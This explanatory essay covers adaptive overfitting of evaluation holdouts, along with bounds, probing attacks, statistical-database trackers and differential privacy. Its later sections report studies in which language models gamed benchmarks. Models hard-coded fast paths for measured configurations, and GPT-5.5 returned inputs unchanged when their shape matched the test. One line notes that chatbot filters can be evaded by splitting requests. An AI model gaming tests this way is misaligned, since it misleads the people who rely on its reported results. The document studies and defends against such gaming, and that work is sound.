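In a simple version, the submitter first predicts label 2 for all 10,000 items, then divides the items into 1,000 groups of ten. For each group, one submission changes only that group's predictions to label 1. If the score rises, the group contains more 1s than 2s, and the final submission uses label 1 for that group. Otherwise it uses label 2.

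With two classes and coin-toss labels, the more common label in a group of ten covers 6.2 items on average, so the final score is about 62%, slightly better than the plain majority vote. With ten classes, the same 1,001 submissions reach about 15.3%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. The rise over guessing shrinks from 12.3 points to 5.3, close to the factor of √5 that the theory predicts. The procedure also closely resembles normal development, in which a team tries a change on one kind of case and keeps it if the score goes up.

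Real submitters usually know a lot about the labels already, which brings back some of the danger. Feldman and colleagues attacked the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of 50,000 images in 1,000 categories, using a standard model that classified 75.1% of them correctly. When they started from the model's probabilities, 5,200 queries raised the score by only 0.42 points. Leaving alone the 40,000 images on which the model was most confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. When they also considered only the model's top two guesses for each remaining image, the task became almost a two-class problem and the gain reached 3.0 points.

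In the formulas, n can be read as the number of items that remain hard after the submitter has used everything they know, and m as the number of plausible answers to those items. A large benchmark with many categories can therefore be much easier to overfit than it looks. Even so, the best attack gained only three points from thousands of queries and took some ingenuity, so a well-meaning developer is less likely to find it by accident. The number of classes is one of several possible reasons why real benchmarks show less overfitting than the worst case allows.

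### A limit for every strategy

A submitter might find a better strategy than voting, but we can bound what any strategy can achieve by counting the answers the service could have given. Gallego gives a short proof, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, assuming Hoeffding's inequality.

Suppose that the service answers only yes or no. The first submission is the same whatever the holdout contains. The second has two possible versions, one for each answer to the first, and the third has four. After b answers, there are 2^b possible versions of the final submission. Adding up all the stages gives

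1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^b, which is less than 2^(b+1)

possible submissions. A submitter with a definite strategy could write out this whole tree before the organisers draw the holdout. Every submission on the tree is then fixed in advance, including those that the submitter will never send, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them.

For one fixed submission, the probability that the measured score exceeds the true score by r or more is at most exp(−2nr²). The probability that this happens for at least one submission on the tree is at most 2^(b+1) times that bound. The submissions actually sent are all on the tree, so the same bound covers them. If the submitter makes some choices at random, the argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices, because they do not depend on the holdout.

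Richer answers fit the same argument. An answer with 1,024 possible values creates as many branches as ten yes-or-no answers, so it counts as ten bits. The leaked bits b are the total for the whole transcript, that is, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible transcripts. Setting the probability of failure to β and solving for r gives

r = √( ((b + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n )

With 95% probability, no submission's measured score is inflated by more than r, whatever the strategy. For 100 answers about a holdout of 10,000 items, the margins are:

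| Type of answer | Leaked bits | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 100 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy on 10,000 items | 1,329 | 21.5 |
| Unrestricted 64-bit number | 6,400 | 47.1 |

The tree for 100 yes-or-no answers contains about 2.5 × 10^30 submissions, but the margin is only six points because the formula uses the logarithm of that number.

How much an answer can reveal depends more on its type than on the number of digits shown. An accuracy score on 10,000 items carries at most 13.3 bits, even if the service stores it as a 64-bit number. An answer such as a measured running time could take almost any value, so the safe count is the full 64 bits.

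An organiser can also use the formula to work out how many answers a holdout can support. To keep the margin within five points on 10,000 items, the limit is 66 bits, which allows 66 yes-or-no answers but only five accuracy scores.

Five scores is a very cautious limit, since a majority vote of five random lists would raise the score by less than one point. For 1,000 accuracy scores, the formula gives a margin of 68 points, although a submitter who starts at 50% can gain at most 50, and the attacks described above gain 10 to 12. The margin is so large partly because the formula counts the full 13.3 bits for every accuracy score, even though the scores of random lists nearly all fall in a narrow range around 50%. But an organiser who knows only the number of leaked bits can't improve the formula by much. Gallego also describes an attack with yes-or-no answers that inflates the score in proportion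 to √(b/n), the same rate as the limit.

The bound gives no protection for very small holdouts. Gallego's programming loop measured each program on three configurations over at least ten rounds. Even if it had returned only one bit per round, the margin after ten rounds would have been 1.33 times the range of possible scores. With the detailed speeds it actually returned, the margin was 14.9 times the range. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would have required about 530 configurations with one-bit answers, or about 67,000 with detailed speeds.

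### What no scoring service can guarantee

The voting attack works against a service that reports the exact measured score. A service could instead add noise or calculate its answers in some other way, as long as they stay close to the true scores. Computer scientists have worked out the limits of any such approach, usually for statistical queries, which ask what fraction of the population has some yes-or-no property. A classification method's true accuracy is one example, since it is the fraction of patients the method classifies correctly.

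Exact scores on a test set of n examples become badly wrong after a number of adaptive queries proportional to n. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that a service can efficiently answer roughly n² such queries by adding carefully chosen noise. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient service can stay accurate for much more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n², which matches what Dwork and colleagues achieved.

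Both results assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The records must also be detailed enough that there are far more possible records than the holdout contains. If the holdout were large enough to contain nearly every kind of record in the right proportions, the service could use it to answer any query accurately. When each record is around n² bits long, Steinke and Ullman need no cryptographic assumption, and even a service with unlimited computing power fails after about n² queries.

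The proof uses a submitter who works out which records the service holds. The submitter designs the population, gives each possible record its own secret key, and encrypts the queries so that the service can read them only for the records in its holdout. To answer accurately, the service has to rely on those records, and its answers gradually reveal them.

The method for identifying records comes from fingerprinting codes, which film distributors could use to find which customers had combined their copies to make a pirated one. Hardt and Ullman's submitter needs about n² queries to identify each record, and so about n³ to identify all n records. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to about n² by using an interactive code that drops each record from later queries once it has been identified. The submitter then asks a question for which the holdout is unrepresentative, and the service answers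 it incorrectly.

Unlike any ordinary competitor, the submitter in the proof chose the population and knows everything about it except which records the organisers drew. The theorems therefore show that a service cannot guarantee accuracy to every possible submitter beyond about n² queries, but they do not predict when a real leaderboard will fail. For 10,000 items, n² is 100 million queries, before accounting for the constants in the theorems. A service with enormous computing power can exceed this limit and accurately answer exponentially many adaptive queries if the number of possible records is not too large.

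Below n² queries, it is less clear how much data a service needs for a given accuracy. To answer k queries with an error of at most α, standard noise-adding methods need about √k/α² items, while the known lower limit is about √k/α + 1/α². For 10,000 queries and an error of five percentage points, that is 40,000 items compared with 2,400, leaving out constants and logarithms. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) describes this gap as a central question in the field.

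These methods all rely on random noise. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that randomness is necessary if the submitter has unlimited computing power. Such a submitter can make any service without randomness wrong by more than ten points within about n·log n yes-or-no queries. The researchers obtained the current version of the proof using ChatGPT.

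In a simplified form of the attack, the submitter lists every holdout the organisers could have drawn. Because the service has no randomness, the submitter can calculate how it would answer each query for each possible holdout. The submitter then keeps submitting queries for which any accurate answer rules out a substantial fraction of the remaining list, until only one holdout is left. The list is far too long for any real computer to process. Against submitters with realistic computing power, a service doesn't need outside randomness. It can extract a few random bits from the holdout itself and expand them into a longer sequence with a standard cryptographic generator.

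## How yes-or-no answers reveal thresholds and test conditions

Some services tell the submitter only whether a submission passed. Each answer then carries at most one bit, but the submitter chooses which question it answers.

### Finding a hidden pass mark

Suppose a service accepts a program only if it finishes within a secret time limit, which is a whole number of milliseconds from 1 to 1,000. The submitter can add a pause to a fast program to make it take any chosen time. The first submission takes 501 milliseconds. If it passes, the limit is between 501 and 1,000, and if it fails, the limit is between 1 and 500. Either way, 500 possible limits remain, and the next submission splits those in half.

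The number of possible limits falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so ten queries are always enough. Nine queries can't always identify the limit, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 combinations. For example, if the limit is 330 milliseconds, the submission at 501 fails, 251 passes, 376 fails and 313 passes, so the limit must lie between 313 and 375.

Adaptive queries greatly reduce the number of submissions needed. A submitter who had to fix every submission in advance would need 999, because leaving out any time from 2 to 1,000 milliseconds would make two neighbouring limits impossible to tell apart.

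Doubling the scale adds only one query. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of a learner who must find where a row of points switches from one label to the other. The learner needs about 20 labels with repeated halving, compared with a million when learning from random examples.

In the time-limit example, the submitter knows how long each program takes. Halving also works when the hidden pass mark applies to accuracy on secret labels and the submitter doesn't know how accurate each submission is. If the submitter has one list of predictions for the 1,000 hospital patients that passes and another that fails, changing the first into the second one prediction at a time gives a chain of at most 1,001 lists. The submitter repeatedly tests the middle list and keeps the half of the chain that starts with a pass and ends with a fail. After about ten queries, two neighbouring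 lists remain, one that passes and one that fails.

Those two lists differ in a single prediction, so the passing list must have exactly the minimum number of correct predictions needed to pass. Each further change to one prediction in that list then reveals a label, as it did with rounded scores, because the list fails only if the changed prediction was right. About 1,000 further queries reveal every label, and the submitter can then find the pass mark by counting the correct predictions in the passing list. Hiding the accuracy behind a pass mark adds only about ten queries to this patient-by-patient probe.

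Both searches need a pass and a fail to start from, and the pass may be hard to find. Dasgupta shows in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that finding one can take far longer than the halving that follows. If one random submission in 1,000 passes, the submitter needs around 1,000 attempts to find a pass. A developer who already has a passing submission can skip this step.

### Recovering the weights in a scoring rule

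Many services combine several measures into one verdict. Suppose a programming contest gives each entry up to 1,000 points for each of speed, accuracy and economy with memory. An entry passes if

5 × speed + 3 × accuracy + 2 × economy ≥ 7,000

The submitter can measure speed, accuracy and economy but knows neither their weights nor the pass mark. An entry with 800 points on each measure passes, with a weighted total of 8,000. The submitter then slows the program, leaving the other two measures alone, and finds by repeated halving that it can lose 200 points of speed before it fails. The same search gives 333 points for accuracy and 500 for economy.

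A measure's weight is inversely proportional to how much of that measure the entry can lose and still pass. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1/200 to 1/333 to 1/500, or almost exactly 5 to 3 to 2. Each of the three searches takes at most ten queries, so 30 queries are enough to recover the rule. Only the ratios matter, because doubling all the weights and the pass mark would leave every verdict unchanged.

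In general, an entry with d measures passes if w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d ≥ θ, where the w's are the weights, the x's are the measures and θ is the pass mark. Each point on the boundary between pass and fail gives one equation, and d suitable points determine the weights relative to θ. If the submitter doesn't know whether a measure counts for or against an entry, one more query shows which. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) uses this search in a more general setting. One query far out along a line shows which end passes, and repeatedly halving the interval then finds where the line crosses the boundary.

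Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a halfspace, and they call a question about a point the learner chooses a membership query. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) notes that describing a halfspace to within an error of ε takes about d·log(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of measures, so any method needs at least that many yes-or-no answers, up to a constant factor. For three measures and an error of one in 1,000, that is about 30 answers, so the simple search above is close to the minimum.

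Their own method also works when no weighted rule fits every verdict, as happens when measurements are noisy. It assumes that the measures follow a normal distribution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about d queries, plus at most 1/p more to find the first example of the rarer verdict, where p is the probability of that verdict.

The saving depends on being able to tailor each submission. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a learner who can only choose from a ready-made random pool needs about d/p answers, again ignoring logarithms, unless the pool is exponentially large. With 50 measures and a 1% pass rate, d/p is 5,000, while d + 1/p is 150. A submitter who can slow a program down by exactly 37 milliseconds can therefore need far fewer answers than one who can only choose from old entries.

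Some scoring rules are much harder to recover. Suppose an entry either has or lacks each of 20 features. Some features add a point, the others subtract one, and the pass mark equals the number of features that add a point. An entry then passes only if it has every rewarded feature and no penalised one. Just one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations does, and each failure rules out only the combination submitted, so the submitter has to try them one by one. Halving doesn't help because each feature is either present or absent, with no values in between.

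Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014), in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, compare such problems to using a scale that shows only whether a set of objects weighs more than a fixed, unknown amount. They cite a proof that learning the exact rule for n features takes nearly 2^n queries when weights can be −1, 0 or 1. When the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, their own method needs only about n^t queries, up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is manageable for small t.

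### Learning which test cases are commoner

Knowing the scoring rule helps a submitter decide where to put their effort, but it doesn't make the measured score a worse estimate of the true score. One-bit answers can also make that estimate worse. Gallego proved this with an attack in which the submitter learns only which kinds of test case happen to be overrepresented in the holdout, and never learns a correct answer.

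Suppose a service tests programs on a holdout of 4,000 inputs, drawn at random from a population in which 1,000 input sizes are equally common. A program can read the size of its input and behave differently depending on that size. Programs score between 0 and 1 on each input, and a reference program scores 0.5 on all of them. The holdout has four inputs of each size on average, but by chance it may have six of one size and three of another.

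The service answers only one question, whether a submission scored at least as high as the reference. The attack has three steps:

1. Sort the 1,000 sizes into 500 pairs.
2. For each pair, submit a program that earns 1 on one size, 0 on the other and 0.5 on all the rest. If the holdout has six inputs of the favoured size and three of the other, the total rises by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the service answers yes. If the numbers are the other way round, the total falls and the answer is no.
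3. Build a final program that earns 1 on the commoner size in every pair and 0 on the rarer one.

The final program's true score is exactly 0.5. The two sizes in each pair are equally common in the population, so what the program gains on one it loses on the other. On the holdout it gains more than it loses in every pair where the numbers differ. With N inputs, m sizes and a gain or loss of σ per input, the rise is

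σ/N × (the sum of the differences within the pairs)

Gallego's theorem guarantees an expected rise of at least

(σ/8) × √(m/N)

provided m is even and no more than a quarter of N. Here N is 4,000, m is 1,000 and σ is 0.5, so the guarantee is 0.0625 × 0.5, or about 0.031, from 500 queries.

The actual rise is typically much larger than the guaranteed minimum. When two sizes each average four inputs, they differ by about 2.2 inputs on average, so the 500 pairs contribute a total difference of about 1,110. Multiplying this by 0.5/4,000 gives a rise of 0.14, which brings the measured score to about 0.64. In Gallego's simulations, the rises were also about 4.4 times the guaranteed minimum. Under the transcript-counting bound, the rise after 500 one-bit answers is at most 0.21 with 95% probability.

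The rise depends on the ratio of m to N, so a small holdout is vulnerable after few queries. With 48 inputs and 12 sizes, six comparisons produce the same rise of about 0.14.

As with the majority vote, the submitter can prepare all the comparisons in advance and adapt only the final program. The attack needs programs that can tell kinds of test case apart and treat them differently. This is easy in an ordinary test suite for code, because the program has to read its input's size and settings to work.

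### What language models did with measured configurations

Gallego's experiment with graphics-processor programs tested whether language models write such programs without being told to. It had two suites of tasks, one with 10 problems from scientific computing and one with 12 from cryptography. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each run started from a working but unoptimised program and lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

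In each round, the model saw the task description, the best program so far and feedback on its last attempt. Each program was measured in several configurations, typically three per task, which differed in settings such as the problem size or the number system. For each configuration, the feedback included whether the output was correct, the running time, the throughput and how close the program came to the hardware's limit. The overall score was the geometric mean across the configurations, or zero if any output was wrong. The prompt explained this formula, and the loop used the score to decide whether to keep a new program.

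Each task also had one configuration that the loop never ran. Gallego tested the final program on it once, after the search ended, and never gave the result to a model. The search therefore adapted only to the measured configurations, and the unseen one served as a held-out test.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. In 37 of these, the final program was also correct and at least 5% faster on the unseen configuration. On one task, GPT-5.5 made the program 46 times as fast on the measured configurations and 27 times as fast in a number system the loop had never tested.

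The other 16 gains, or 30%, did not carry over. The table groups these and four suspicious passes by cause, with speeds relative to the starting program:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Measured | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the measured settings only | 9 | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Wrong results in code that the search never ran | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5× | wrong output |
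| Method suited only to the measured data | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Special code for a disclosed "unseen" setting | 4, counted as passes | Kyber encryption, GPT-5.5 | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| No room for a speed-up | 2 | Large number transform, Gemini | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The largest group includes the program with a fast path for the value 2. Opus described that change as "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The task description had forbidden hard-coding such values. The program didn't break this rule, because it read the value when it ran and then checked whether it was 2.

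A program can be tailored to the measured settings without any such check. In another task, Opus doubled the speed by rewriting a multiplication routine that the program used three times per thread in the measured configurations. The unseen configuration used the routine 15 times per thread, which overflowed the processor's fastest memory and slowed the program to about a third of its original speed. Opus did not mention the unseen configuration in any of its ten rounds of reasoning.

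In Gemini's lookup program, a separate section for another number system had one constant that was off by five units in about 8.6 billion. The search never ran that section, so the mistake had no effect. In the bucket task, the measured data spread points evenly across buckets, while the unseen data sent about 38% of them to a single bucket. Gemini's method queued those points, and almost all of the gain disappeared.

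The four suspicious passes occurred because three task descriptions accidentally named the setting that was supposed to stay unseen, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego reran these tasks with all three models, with and without the disclosure. Four of the nine final programs had code written for that setting when the description named it. None of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code without the disclosure, although a fifth pair did.

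The disclosure's effect on speed is less clear. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting program on the unseen setting when the model knew about that setting, and 0.68 times as fast when it didn't. But the other two models failed on that setting with the disclosure and passed without it. Seven of nine programs passed with the disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. With one run per condition, chance could explain much of this, so the code is better evidence than the speeds.

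Gallego presents the study as evidence of the problem and how it works, not as a comparison of models. All runs used one type of chip, and each model attempted each task once. A standard 95% interval around the 30% figure runs from about 20% to 44%, even before accounting for the three models sharing the same tasks.

A language model assigned the causes, and the researchers reviewed them. A second language model, which wasn't given the first one's grades, matched it on the cause in 15 of 21 cases and on whether the program had gamed the test in 18 of 21. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs, the program with the fast path for the value 2 did not reappear, but a different program had almost the same slowdown on the unseen configuration. In another repeat, the original speed-up did not recur.

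The study had no comparison runs without feedback, so it can't show how much of the tailoring came from the repeated scores and how much from the task descriptions. GPT-5.5 explained one shortcut by saying that the benchmark sizes were already known. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar shortcuts when models got no feedback. They gave seven models 250 graphics-programming problems and took the fastest correct program out of five independent attempts at each.

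The standard tests for those problems used only random inputs between 0 and 1. One problem asked for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether its input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. Since the test had no negative numbers, the program passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

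Zhang and colleagues then tested every program on three additional versions of the inputs, which were three times as large, one hundredth as large, and reversed in sign. Most of the programs that failed did so on the reversed signs. Four shortcuts still passed, but they disappeared when the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and had the models write the programs again. A submitter can therefore fit a program to test conditions without any queries if the instructions include those conditions. Submitters can also learn the conditions from repeated feedback, which in Gallego's loop also rewarded programs that exploited them.

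### Test conditions from a short, guessable list

Removing a test setting from the instructions helps only if the submitter can't guess it. In Gallego's repeat runs, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for a 32-byte hash even though the description no longer mentioned one, because 32 bytes is a standard size in published cryptography. The program did well on the unseen setting because the model had optimised every size it listed. But the test no longer measured how the program would perform on a size the model had not considered.

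The Kyber task has the same weakness. Its arithmetic depends on a number called the modulus, and the published standards use only a few values, such as 3,329, 8,380,417 and 12,289. A program with a separate branch for each value covers them all. A submitter who works carefully on only one branch can use feedback to choose which one.

The problem size has far more possible values. Suppose the organisers draw it from about 100,000 values, none with a probability above 1 in 100,000. Each branch in a program is then like a lottery ticket for one size. Gallego proved that a program with L such branches can gain at most

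2σL × √(p/N)

in expectation, where p is the probability of the likeliest value. With 128 branches and 2,048 test cases, that is 0.018σ. If the 2,048 cases came instead from 128 equally likely kinds that a program could list, the one-bit attack would be sure to gain 0.031σ on average, and in simulations it gained about 0.14σ.

The specific values a test uses matter, as well as their range. In two of Gallego's tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote programs with special code for grids whose sides were powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. The unseen grids had sides of 192 and 1,536, so the special code didn't apply, and the measured gains disappeared.

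A long list of possible values does not stop every attack. A submitter can divide 100,000 sizes into a few equally likely ranges and treat each range as one kind of test case. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, attacking ranges worked more than 40 times as well as attacking individual values. A wide choice of sizes also doesn't catch a method that suits only evenly spread data, as in the bucket task. To catch that, the organisers have to vary the data itself in ways the submitter can't foresee. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own altered inputs. Submitters could anticipate a fixed set of changes, and feedback on which ones a program failed would help them pass without fixing the underlying mistake.

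An annual competition for SMT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied, selects test problems at random using a seed that is partly determined after entries close. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) describes how the organisers calculate the seed. They add numbers supplied by the entrants to the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange composite index on the first trading day on or after a set date. The stated purpose is to prevent the organisers from favouring anyone, but the method also prevents entrants from working out the selection before they submit.

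The problems still come from a public library, so a solver could store all the answers. The organisers use the same seed to scramble the problems they select, and they treat any attempt to recognise a problem from its form as cheating. Tjark Weber of Uppsala University showed that the scrambling method the competition had used since 2011 did not hide which problem was which, and he proposed a stronger one.

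## Why checking each submission or answer alone misses the leak

Suppose an organiser tries to stop label probing with per-query review, which means inspecting each submission and its score before releasing the score. The reviewer sees one file and one number at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones, so they will miss the probing however careful they are.

### Two files that differ in one prediction

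In the example of the 1,000 hospital patients, file F predicts "no" for patient 417. File G is identical except that it predicts "yes" for that patient. F scores 71.2% and G scores 71.3%, so patient 417 returned to hospital.

Alice has trained a model whose predictions happen to match G exactly, and she submits them once. Bob submits F and then G. When G arrives, the reviewer sees the same file and the same score in both cases. A rule that uses only the file and the score therefore can't block Bob's probe without being equally likely to block Alice's honest entry.

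Examining the score more closely doesn't help either. Someone who saw only G and its score would know that 713 predictions were right, and would give the prediction for patient 417 a 71.3% chance of being right. About 2^860 lists of outcomes would still be possible. Adding the score of F rules out only 29% of those lists, or about half a bit of information, but that 29% includes every list in which patient 417 stayed out of hospital. The two scores together therefore reveal that patient's outcome, which neither score reveals alone.

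Bob can still learn individual labels if the service accepts only files with an even number of "yes" predictions, so that any two accepted files differ in at least two places. He starts from an accepted file and makes three new versions, changing the predictions for patients 1 and 2, for patients 1 and 3, and for patients 2 and 3. Let e₁ be +1 if changing the prediction for patient 1 makes it right and −1 if it makes it wrong, and define e₂ and e₃ in the same way. The number of correct predictions changes by e₁ + e₂, e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₃. Adding the first two changes and subtracting the third gives 2e₁, which reveals the label for patient 1, and the other two labels follow. The rule excludes half of all possible files, but three submissions after the baseline still reveal three labels, just as they would without it.

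The same is true of any memoryless rule that accepts more than half of the 2^1000 possible files and returns their exact accuracy. Each score gives Bob one linear equation in the 1,000 unknown outcomes, and 1,000 independent equations determine them all. He can find enough independent equations unless all the accepted files satisfy some linear constraint. At most half of all files can satisfy any one constraint, because changing the prediction for a patient who appears in it turns a file that satisfies it into one that doesn't. Stricter rules can also leak every label. The file that predicts "no" for everyone and the 1,000 files with a single "yes" are a tiny fraction of the total, but their scores are enough to reveal all the outcomes.

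Filters that judge each chatbot answer separately have the same weakness, because a user can split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions.

### What a reviewer can find in a single file

Some leaks fit into one query, and per-query review can stop those. One example is a log-loss submission with prime-number odds, a pattern no ordinary model produces. Whitehill's files in the cervical-image contest also looked strange, with probabilities of exactly 1/3 for hundreds of images.

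A reviewer can refuse files like these, or the service can accept only two probabilities, such as 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The log-loss then depends only on how many predictions are right, so it reveals no more than an accuracy score. For 1,000 patients, revealing every label would then take at least 101 queries, whereas without this rule one query could be enough.

When submitters send code, a reviewer can read it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one program checked whether its input had the exact shape of the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. A reviewer could find that check without knowing about any earlier submission, just as they could find code that opens the answer file or edits its own score. Tailoring is harder to see when the code contains no such check. For instance, the multiplication routine that Opus rewrote in Gallego's study looked like ordinary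 optimisation.

So per-query review forces a submitter to disguise an attack, and sometimes to use many more queries. Label probing is easy to disguise. Bob can start from a real model's predictions, which makes every file he sends about as plausible as the original. Honest competitors also send files nearly identical to their previous ones, because a small correction to a model often changes only a few predictions.

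### Trackers in statistical databases

Database designers worked on the same problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the total salary in a department, while keeping each person's record confidential. Denning and Schlörer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, explain that even innocuous statistics contain traces of the data behind them, so a user who combines enough of them can infer facts about one person.

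The obvious precaution is to refuse questions about small groups. A database of n people answers only when the group has at least k members. It must also refuse groups of more than n − k, because a user could subtract the answer for a very large group from the total to get the answer for the few people left out. This is a per-query rule because it depends only on the size of the group in the current question.

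In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed how to get around a minimum group size for queries. Their example is a table of 12 university employees, with a minimum of two people per group (k = 2). The user wants Dodd's salary and knows that she is the only female professor of computer science. The database refuses a question about female computer science professors because there is only one. But it reports that the five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

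Jan Schlörer had already described this kind of tracker, which the user must build afresh for each person. Denning and colleagues found a general tracker that works for everyone in the database. It can be any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. To find a total for a small group C, the user asks about everyone who is in C or in T, and then about everyone who is in C or outside T. Between them, these two questions count the members of C twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for the whole database leaves the total for C:

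q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

In the example, the seven men can serve as T, and C is the group of female computer science professors:

| Group in the question | Members | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the other two gives $15,000 again. The database's rules allow all four questions. C has fewer than k members and T has at most n − 2k, so together they have no more than n − k.

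A stricter size limit harms honest users more than determined attackers. A general tracker always exists if n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. With k = 4, the table of 12 employees has no general tracker, but Denning and colleagues used a pair of overlapping groups, called a double tracker, to find that Dodd had made a $50 political contribution. A double tracker can work as long as k is no more than a third of n. Above that limit, the database refuses more than two-thirds of all group sizes, but a user can still usually find a tracker for a particular person.

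Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer calculated that when the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, so a user can find one by guessing. In a medical database, he found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. A user who knew ten characteristics of a patient could find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries.

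Label probing uses the same subtraction. When Bob changes one prediction out of 1,000, the 999 unchanged predictions cancel out, as the other women do in Dodd's table. A size limit would not stop him, because every submission already covers all 1,000 patients.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton concluded in *Secure Databases* (1979) that the newer access controls of the time were the wrong tool for preventing leaks across repeated queries. These controls could trace information as it moved from one file to another, but they had "no notion of a history of information already given out".

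### Recovering records from inexact answers

Trackers depend on exact answers, so a database's operator might make every answer slightly wrong. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied this defence in 2003. According to the introductory essay *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, they found that an attacker who sees noisy answers to a fairly large number of simple questions can recover secret information about nearly everyone in the data.

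The simplest version of their argument assumes unlimited computing time. Suppose the hospital service may misstate each score by up to one percentage point, or 10 patients, in either direction. For every possible group of patients, the submitter changes the predictions for that group and compares the score with a baseline. This gives the number of returns in each group to within 10 patients. The submitter then searches for any list of outcomes that fits all these numbers to within 10. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

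Any list the submitter finds can be wrong about at most 40 patients. Some patients may have returned even though the list marks them as not returning. The number of returns in this group is zero according to the list, but is actually the size of the group. The service's count for the group is within 10 of both numbers, so the group has at most 20 members. By the same reasoning, the list marks at most 20 patients as returning who did not return. The submitter therefore has at least 960 of the 1,000 outcomes right. In general, an error of up to E in each count leaves at most 4E mistakes.

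Nobody could carry out this version, because there are 2^1000 possible groups. Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical version that needs only about n random groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. It uses linear programming, a standard method for finding values that satisfy many linear constraints. It recovers all but a small fraction of the records as long as the errors stay well below √n, which is about 32 patients in the hospital example. Larger errors would stop it but need not ruin the scores, because sampling the patients already introduces an error of roughly √n.

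This attack may include no pair of answers that reveals anyone's outcome. A reviewer who compared each new submission with the previous one would catch Bob's change to patient 417 but miss the reconstruction, which combines about a thousand or more answers. The essay quotes a rule from a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

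### Differential privacy and how leaks add up

Dinur and Nissim's attacks led directly to differential privacy, which measures how much an answer can reveal about one record. If two holdouts are identical except for the record of patient 417, a differentially private service randomises its answers so that it would give any particular answer with nearly the same probability on both. Someone who sees the answer then learns very little about which holdout the service has.

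In the notation of Dwork and colleagues, a service M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two holdouts S and S′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for rare outputs that exceed that limit. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no answer can be more than about 10.5% more likely on one holdout than on the other. Someone who thought patient 417 had a 50% chance of having returned could raise that estimate to at most 52.5% after seeing the answer. Adding random noise, typically about one percentage point, to an accuracy score on 1,000 patients achieves this.

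A reviewer could calculate ε for each answer and approve the answer if ε is at most 0.1. The thousandth answer would pass just like the first, because the noise is the same size each time. But a submitter who sends the same file 1,000 times and averages the scores removes nearly all of the noise, so the reviewer needs to check the total ε over the whole transcript.

Composition theorems are rules for calculating this total. The simplest one adds up the ε values, so 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 give a total of 100. If each answer changes the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, then 1,000 answers together change them by a factor of at most e^100. This holds even if the submitter chooses each query after seeing all the earlier answers.

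Simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every answer points towards the truth as strongly as it can. With random noise, some answers point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove the advanced composition theorem. For k answers that each satisfy ε with no δ of their own, the total is at most

√(2k × ln(1/δ)) × ε + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

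at the price of a small δ for the transcript as a whole. With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8. The first term is 166.2 × 0.1 = 16.6, and the second is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 10.5. The total is about 27.

The second term limits the average drift towards the truth, which grows in proportion to the number of answers. The first allows for luck, which grows only with the square root, as the distance covered in a random walk does. The following table shows how the two totals grow:

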